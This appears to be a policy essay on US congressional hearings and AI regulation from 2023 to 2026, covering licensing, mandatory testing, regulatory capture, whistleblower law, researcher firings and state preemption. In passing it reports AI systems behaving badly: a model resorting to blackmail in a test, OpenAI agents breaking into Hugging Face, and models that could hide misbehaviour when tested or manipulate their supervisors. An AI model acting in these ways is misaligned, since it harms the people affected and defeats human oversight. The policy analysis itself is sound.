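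Graham pressed Montgomery on whether the country needed an agency. She began, "I don't think so," and he replied that he could not understand how IBM could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. She was more receptive later, when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could at least imagine the need for a specialized regulator.

Marcus went further than either executive. He wanted outside scientists to review models before wide release, as happens with new drugs, and a cabinet-level agency that could also recall products afterwards. He proposed an international AI safety research body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He worried that unreliable systems would reach a hundred million people before any outsider had examined them. His proposals did not depend on superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental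 tasks, and he said AGI might be 50 years away.

### What the senators asked about

Thirteen senators questioned the witnesses, and most were more interested in who should regulate AI than in what might go wrong with it. Word counts from the hastily prepared transcript give a rough idea of how they divided their time. Hawley's exchange about elections is about 900 words long, and Blumenthal's on jobs and Blackburn's on songwriters and copyright are each more than 600. Klobuchar split her turn between false information about polling places and payment for local news.

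The word "align", in any form, occurs in only three answers, all by Altman to Booker, in sentences totaling fewer than 130 words. All three answers are about whose values AI systems should follow, which Altman thought society as a whole should decide. He did not discuss in these answers whether developers know how to make a system follow anyone's values. The word occurs twice in his written statement, once in praise of Microsoft's "alignment with our values" and once in the name of the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that had tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own.

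Blumenthal came close to the subject of alignment early in the hearing. He read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and said this could happen in many ways. He did not mention loss of control, and Blumenthal did not ask about it.

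Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether a developer should give a model a written set of values instead of training it on examples of harmful content. Altman replied that both were ways of giving a model values, and that policymakers needed the tools to choose those values. He treated choosing the values as the hard part and the technique as largely available. Marcus disagreed, telling Hirono that no existing method could give an AI system a complete grasp of what counts as harmful, because developers only collect labeled examples and hope that new cases resemble them.

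Near the end of the hearing, Altman said that it had appropriately focused on current risks, but that Congress should also discuss more capable systems. Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he objected to a pause of fixed length. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and would then need to stop. Booker said that nobody was pausing and called AI development "a race."

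Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Hawley was less impressed, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and he asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

### Altman's answer in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified again, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on American competitiveness in AI. He said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A license required before release is a form of government approval, so on its face this conflicts with his earlier call for licensing.

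He may have understood the 2025 question as covering every AI product. In 2023 he had wanted to license only the most powerful models and to spare startups, researchers and open-source developers, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind. But he and the other executives urged a hands-off approach throughout the 2025 hearing, which is hard to attribute to the wording of one question. By his 2023 reasoning, the case for licensing was also stronger in 2025, because he had wanted licenses as AGI approached, and it was presumably nearer by then.

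Politics had changed between the two hearings. In 2023 a Democratic chairman and a Republican like Graham were both talking about an agency, but in 2025 the subject was how to stay ahead of other countries. Altman's main point in 2025 was one he had raised as a caveat in 2023. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked him then what could go wrong with an agency, his first answer was that it might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster.

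OpenAI's interests may have changed too. Altman told Kennedy in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, and his written statement described a nonprofit board in full control and a legal cap on investors' profits. By 2026 investors were hoping for a large public offering. A company preparing to sell shares has more to lose from a delayed product. Still, OpenAI already had a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft when Altman asked for licensing in 2023, so commercial pressure alone does not explain why he had changed his position by 2025.

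The change in politics is the explanation that best fits the timing. That explanation would also make Altman's testimony a poor guide to what OpenAI would accept if a bill were close to passing, since he may adjust his emphasis to suit the committee.

### Jack Clark and mandatory testing, June 2025

Anthropic's Amodei agreed at a July 2023 hearing that the science of AI testing was in its infancy. At a hearing two years later, his colleague Jack Clark gave a similar reason for not yet making tests compulsory.

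Clark, who had testified for OpenAI in 2019, appeared as Anthropic's head of policy at a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China. He told members that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was not enough because "we have to get safety right". He said developers might be able to build what he called a country of geniuses in a data center by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a stronger federal capacity to test models.

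A member then pointed out that the government's safety testing was voluntary and asked whether some minimum of outside verification should be required. Clark replied that it was "too early" because experts first had to design the tests and agree on them, ideally within a year. He said Congress could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, thought the right answer was yes. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he objected that Congress does not need the final tests before it starts to build a system for requiring them. Clark's own dates support the objection. If experts had finished the tests in June 2026 and Congress had only then begun to debate requiring them, it would have had perhaps six months before the technology Clark described arrived.

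Mowshowitz also charged more broadly that Anthropic knew the situation was worse than Congress realized and hid this for strategic reasons. The best support for this is that Clark, asked more than once about automation, talked about gathering data and helping workers adapt but didn't mention Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The charge is weaker on misalignment, because Clark said in his opening statement that Anthropic's own model had resorted to blackmail in a test. Asked about AI systems that do their own research, he said nobody would want a system capable of blackmail to design its successor. But when Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about such behavior, Clark said no, because companies publish this research, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

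Another member asked Clark whether making AI safe meant developing it more slowly. He answered that "so far" there was no trade-off, and compared safety research to the airbags and seat belts that had helped carmakers sell more cars. Mowshowitz, though irritated, thought this was true at the time but expected real trade-offs later.

### The calls to slow down, September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it made models more capable. He wrote that he no longer thought investing in safety was enough, because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer and the work on risks needed time to catch up. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

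He also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and said it could have been far worse. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Other executives endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication at 10 a.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed his AI laboratory, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

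Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman also promised access. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block any that proved unsafe. Her proposal was close to one that Altman had made in 2023 and dismissed in 2025, and it went much further than what Clark had been willing to endorse fifteen months earlier.

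Amodei argued that democracies could safely slow AI development only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The time his plan would gain therefore depends on the size of that lead, and anyone who thinks the lead is small has reason to think the plan would achieve little.

The executives' agreement did not extend to legislation. Two days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was skeptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

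### The proposals of November 2026

In November, Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed five of them: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one, too fast for people to keep up. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei still opened by asserting, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

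OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as confidence in alignment and security grew and as people became more capable.

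Altman and Brockman's reasoning goes beyond anything Altman told senators in 2023. They wrote that even a "perfectly aligned" system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving the alignment problem would not be enough to keep people in charge, because they could not check whether a system far beyond them was still doing what they wanted.

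Like the 2023 plan, the proposal would require a developer to show that a model is safe before crossing a threshold. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency to enforce this requirement with the power to revoke a company's license, whereas in 2026 he and Brockman asked rival laboratories to agree to it. Such an agreement is quicker to reach than a statute and can cover companies that Congress does not regulate. But a company that breaks it loses only its reputation, unless a government adds a penalty. Booker's remark that nobody was pausing also applies, since each company has a reason to break the agreement if it suspects that the others will.

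### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have accused the companies of seeking rules that would help them more than the public, which is usually called regulatory capture. The term covers two complaints. At a 2023 hearing, Hawley argued that an agency would come to serve the companies it was supposed to watch. At the same hearing, Marcus described to Welch how rules can be so burdensome that only big companies can comply, which keeps small ones out.

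Marcus's version depends on fixed costs. Suppose a rule requires an audit that costs $20 million. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI would barely notice, while a startup with $30 million in the bank would have to give up. The large company might welcome the rule even if the audit found nothing useful, because it would remove a competitor.

In 2023, Altman said regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and a few others, and leave room for startups and open-source projects. A licensing threshold protects a small company that intends to stay small, but it does less for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which would need a license just as it became a serious rival. Altman also told Booker that few companies would be able to train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. If computing power already costs billions, the price of a license probably excludes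 few additional competitors. Booker asked whether such concentration was dangerous, and Altman replied that it also had benefits, because there would be fewer companies to watch closely. This is a reasonable point about supervision, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which was already in the lead.

Critics again raised the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's essay. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt.

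Karpf made a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, and he asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

A slowdown can favor the leading company even if compliance costs nothing, because that company stays ahead for longer. This explains Amodei's support better than his rivals' support. Musk and Altman were losing ground to Anthropic, according to Karpf, and would ordinarily want the chance to catch up. Musk has another interest, however, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. All four companies might also gain at the expense of open-source developers and others who have not reached the frontier. With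 the midterm elections 51 days away, Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

In his September essay, Amodei replied that Anthropic had advocated regulation for years, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and cited his 2023 Senate testimony as an example. A long record of asking for rules does not show whether a company is sincerely concerned or hopes to burden its rivals. Financial costs that a company accepts before any law requires them are better evidence. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, and in September Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both decisions probably cost money, although a company may also postpone a share sale for ordinary business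 reasons.

In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas for superintelligence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said some of them, such as auditing and incident reporting, were good. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was the committee's biggest donor, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was considered a force behind it.

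The donations are evidence against taking OpenAI's public requests at face value, but they do not fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would pay for strict rules with high fixed costs, while a committee that wants lighter rules for the whole industry would help those rivals too. The donations look more like an ordinary attempt to avoid regulation, combined with public support for rules that Congress had not yet written. Blumenthal said in 2023 that he had met many industries that favor rules in general but oppose every particular rule, though he exempted the witnesses in front of him.

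The changes each company requested to draft bills would be better evidence than speeches for deciding between these explanations. If OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep out competitors, they would probably support expensive paperwork and resist any power to block their own models. If they mainly want to avoid regulation, they would probably ask lawmakers to weaken both the paperwork requirements and the blocking power. If they are worried about losing control of AI, they would probably accept a blocking power even when the first model it stops is likely to be theirs. Heck's public request for such a power is consistent with that worry, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same thing in private.

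Comparing what OpenAI told different governments in the same month could help explain why Altman changed his position. If the company opposed requiring approval before release when it spoke to Washington but accepted it elsewhere, the likely reason would be politics. If it opposed such rules everywhere once it began to plan a share sale, the likely reason would be its own interests. A senator could also ask Altman whether he would support a bill that required government approval only for models above the threshold he described in 2023. No one could ask him at the *Rogue AI* hearing on September 30, 2026, because he was not there.

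## Former employees who asked for protection and outside scrutiny

A senator who wants to check an AI company's safety claims usually has to ask the company, which ran the tests, keeps the results and decides how much to publish. Several former employees have told lawmakers that Congress should fix this first. They argue that outsiders cannot judge whether a company's models are aligned until employees can report problems without losing their jobs and independent experts can examine the evidence.

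People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support protection for insiders and outside scrutiny, since a company with safe models would also benefit if someone credible confirmed they were safe. But the argument assumes that insiders know important things the companies have not published.

### The hearing of September 17, 2024

Blumenthal's subcommittee heard sworn testimony from four witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Hawley welcomed them by recalling the many executives who had sat in the same seats and always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying.

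Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people can understand and control AI systems, and he had the most to say about alignment. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he explained that trainers reward a model when it appears to be doing the right thing. He wrote that developers will need other methods once a system can manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehavior until after its release. OpenAI had assigned its Superalignment team to find them. Saunders told the senators that the team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years.

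He also said that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and OpenAI was telling the public that it took security seriously.

Toner had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she wrote that the experience taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a board that was supposed to coordinate safety between Microsoft and OpenAI. Later, OpenAI had launched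 a voice assistant the day before a rival Google event, and people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

Both stories had already appeared in the press. Toner said there were more examples but did not describe them, and she told Hawley that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. So although she was a former board member testifying under oath to senators who wanted her help, she told them little about OpenAI that had not already been reported. Her testimony is weak evidence of what went on inside the company, but how little she disclosed supports her argument that lawmakers lack information.

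Hawley then read from Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman had said that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release and brings in outside experts and independent audits. He asked Toner whether that was accurate. She answered that it could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that it left out how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives those people have. Altman's statement would be true whether a safety team helped design a product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before launch and did what it could. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, Toner said it depended on how fast the research went, and that she had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

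Harris had worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on elections and responsible AI teams, neither of which still existed. He called voluntary self-regulation a myth and wanted laws that use "shall" instead of "may". He also told Blumenthal a story he knew from at least two of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest. A company that believes this will spend just enough on safety to stay ahead of the worst performer. Harris's experience was in social media, but the same incentive would apply to alignment research.

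Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had moved to Hugging Face, was mainly concerned about harms that AI was already causing. At Google she had found that companies reward launches, so she and her colleagues turned some of their ethics work into something a company could launch, the "model card", which records what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She wanted the government to require such documentation and to fund research that companies neglect.

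Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Saunders added that employees needed a clear point of contact in government. Toner and Saunders also wanted outside scrutiny. Toner asked for rules requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their safety tests, incidents and internal use of models, and for a federal authority to license independent auditors. Saunders asked for outside testing before and after release, with the results shared.

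Durbin doubted that the government could regulate an industry it did not understand. He pointed out that the government had built the atomic bomb itself, whereas private companies were building AI. Disclosure rules would help by letting officials see what the companies see, but officials would still need the expertise to interpret it. Toner's list included hiring more technical staff for that reason.

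### What whistleblower law leaves out

Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he and other current and former employees of AI companies had signed. The letter argues that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry the signers are not yet regulated.

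An engineer might find that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and her company might release it anyway. Unless a law required the company to hold the model back, she has no illegal act to report and may have no protection if the company fires her for reporting what she found. The gap in protection is therefore widest where Congress has written the fewest rules, which includes almost all of alignment.

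In July 2024, a complaint became public in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company was illegally using restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman in an August 1 letter what OpenAI had changed in its agreements so that employees could go to federal regulators without penalty, the Press Herald (2024) reported.

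On May 15, 2025, Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would forbid employers to punish a worker for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. An "AI violation" includes breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part fills the gap the letter described, because it would protect workers who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

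The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors. They could report a problem to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a manager with the power to deal with it. A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department, then seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and damages. Employment contracts could not waive these rights. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of similar laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines.

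The word "specific" could determine which warnings qualify. A report that a company had stopped monitoring a model during a dangerous test would probably qualify. Saunders's broader warning that no one knows how to make AGI safe might not, because it describes the state of the science and applies to every company.

The bill also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. AIWI analyzed the bill and found that it already does most of what a strong law would, but warned that it could leave some of the best-placed witnesses unprotected, such as evaluators whom companies contract to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The bill would make it safer for employees to tell Congress about problems they know of, but it would not require companies to publish anything or give outsiders access, which might reveal problems that employees have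 missed.

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose Senate committee has jurisdiction over it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The last action listed on the tracker BillTrack50 is still the bill's referral to Cassidy's committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

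### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. One reason he gave was that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030. The Reuters article *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that alarm about AI had grown after his announcement, while Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. The terms they were discussing would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products.

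It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared within days of the resignation. Sanders did mention a recent departure from Anthropic when he invited senators to his briefing, so at least one member of Congress was using it to persuade others. The government auditors would have given outsiders some of the access that Toner had requested two years earlier. But President Trump suggested that no new rules were necessary, which made a bill unlikely to become law.

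On October 5, Coxon repeated his warning under questioning by members of the New York City Council, saying that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. He appeared beside Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon also said he had spent his last months at Anthropic trying to automate his own job. He said that AI was writing most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

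Coxon's remark about code is more useful to a legislator than his forecast. An auditor could find out within weeks how much AI-written code Anthropic's engineers review, and Coxon was in a position to know. Working at a laboratory taught him more about current models than most people know, but his forecast depends on future systems that nobody has observed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

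In early October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a breach of trust and said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the three had done.

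The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

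OpenAI was reported later that month to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

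People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing, so the messages don't settle the matter, and they may have erased evidence that could have cleared the researchers. The public has OpenAI's summary of its own investigation and the denials of the people it fired. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August, though it could investigate only because OpenAI had invited it.

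Meanwhile, on August 10, Texas Democrat Greg Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic directly about their security incidents. On September 2 he called OpenAI's reply "insufficient", partly because the company had not released the logs he asked for, according to Rep. Casar's office (2026). On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

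The October letter gives a stronger reason to protect insiders than the dismissals do. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the lawmakers' letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered Casar in August, and the lawmakers' source for them was *The New York Times*. If that account is right, members of Congress had to learn from a newspaper that employees had warned of the problem, even after asking the company about the incident.

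Even if Grassley's bill had been law, it would have given the three researchers only limited help. It would not have covered conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager at OpenAI. It would have protected the two employees who went to their executives and let them go to Casar as well.

### Trade secrets, security and the people who leave

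The *Right to Warn* letter accepts that companies have good reasons for keeping some things confidential. Competitors would like to know how OpenAI trains its models, and a researcher can't always describe a safety problem without explaining the method that caused it. The signers asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent organization. They agreed that employees should use such a process before going public if one exists, and they wanted companies to protect trade secrets throughout.

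Toner took up the same problem in 2025, when she testified on trade secrets to a House subcommittee chaired by Darrell Issa, a California Republican. According to the text on the website of CSET, the Georgetown research center where she worked, she told members that the government has equally critical national security interests in protecting the secrets of leading AI companies and in understanding and monitoring the technology they are building. She thought it could pursue both, and her proposal for licensed auditors shows how. An auditor who has promised confidentiality could read the logs that OpenAI would not release to Casar without revealing anything to competitors. The public still would not see the logs and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company, so much would depend on who pays the auditor and who can revoke the license.

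Security is a more serious objection, since foreign governments want these models too. Free Press Journal reported that shortly before the October dismissals became public, the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position has reason to scrutinize employees who send self-deleting messages. But employees are also the people most likely to notice poor security, as Saunders did, and Grassley's bill would protect them when they report it. It protects only "lawful" acts and only reports to officials and managers, so it would not protect someone who posted a model's code online. The bill does not set up the point of contact that Saunders wanted, so an engineer with a sensitive document would still have to work out which office could receive it safely.

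Critics can also object that people who resign in protest are probably not typical employees. Those who think the risks are under control tend to stay, and Congress does not invite them to a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Some who leave also have other grievances. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February, for varying reasons. Turner left DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, although he also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

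Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, so the people who left that company were not a small fringe. That doesn't show that they were right, and safety researchers were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with. Executives are no more representative, as Hawley pointed out, because they have a financial interest in playing down the risks.

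A better answer is to ask witnesses like these for facts that others can check. A witness's pessimism about the future does not affect whether OpenAI's access controls had holes or whether its executives ignored a warning. In 2024 Toner said that people inside several companies had asked for outside rules to help them slow down, but none of them was at the witness table. If current employees could speak to Congress without risking their jobs, the sample of witnesses would also be less skewed, because senators would not have to rely so heavily on people who had already quit.

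## The case for putting innovation and competition with China first

Ted Cruz opened the first Senate hearing on AI in 2016 by warning against ceding leadership to China. He was still making that argument on September 29, 2026, when heblocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Cruz was then chairman of the Commerce Committee. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

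Supporters of this view argue that early rules lock in mistakes, that differing state laws burden developers, and that a US pause would let China take the lead. They can accept much of what researchers and former employees told Congress about alignment and still oppose most of the measures those researchers and employees sought.

### Rules that come too early

A bipartisan House task force published a report on AI in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. On the day Cruz blocked the bill, Mike Johnson, the Louisiana Republican who was then Speaker of the House, told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the report's principles and legislative proposals, and that consensus was elusive, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a careful report could go out of date in 21 months, a law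 passed on the same day might have too, and Congress finds it much harder to replace a law than to ignore a report.

How fast a rule goes out of date depends on what is in it. A law that listed the dangerous models of 2024 would have been useless by 2026, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the task force's call for a stronger science of AI evaluation more urgent. Johnson's example is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to test their models and report what they find.

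Nuclear power is the usual historical example. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a House committee in June 2025 that the country lacked ready nuclear energy largely because of a "regulatory overcorrection". Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that he drew the opposite conclusion from Johnson's and wanted federal "smart guardrails" soon, because he expected a frightened Congress to impose the harshest rules after an accident. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the same warning at that hearing.

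Waiting therefore avoids bad rules only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told reporters in September 2026 that if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election, senators should return to Washington to deal with it. A law Congress wrote in those weeks would probably have been hastier than anything Cruz was objecting to.

### The moratorium on state laws

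Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Its supporters complain of a "patchwork" in which a developer has to follow different rules in every state. In 2025 they tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though they had not first passed federal rules to replace the state ones.

The moratorium on state AI regulation was part of a budget bill that the House passed by a single vote. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal money. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so a state could keep regulating AI if it gave up the grant.

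Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the last days before the vote. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, first accepted the provision and then reopened the question. She reportedly wanted the text to make clear that a state would risk only its share of a new $500 million fund, not its share of the whole $42.5 billion program. Cruz said he had meant only the new money. Split evenly, the fund would give each state $10 million, and Transformer thought California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth losing that money.

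Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked Thune to drop the provision, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote against it in *The Washington Post*. Three more Republican senators, including Rick Scott of Florida, had expressed dissatisfaction. A Meta-funded group said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the provision.

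On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The vote shows that hardly any senator would defend a ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them. But the margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since a majority that large must include senators who liked the idea. Cruz was still insisting in September 2026 that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

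### Kratsios before the House, January 2026

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from them, a tactic the Senate had just abandoned. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the order before a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026.

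Kratsios argued that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules favors "deep-pocketed" technology firms, which cope with it best, while small ones struggle to comply, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Gary Marcus had made the same point to senators in 2023. Kratsios said the administration approached AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". He wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, rather than a single rule for the whole technology. He also wanted the US to resist "global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere.

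His argument about costs supports having a single set of rules, but it does not show how strict those rules should be. A strict federal law would end the patchwork just as effectively as a lenient one. The argument also applies poorly to the state law closest to the alignment problem, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. That law puts its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it places little burden on startups. Most other state efforts, according to Duball, concern chatbots and automated decisions, where small companies might face many different rules.

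Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, was more accommodating to the states than the order. He thought Congress should first define what only the federal government may regulate and leave the rest to the states. Kratsios named three kinds of state law that the order would have Congress leave alone: child safety, computing and data infrastructure, and the government's own purchases and use of AI. None of these covers the safety of frontier models.

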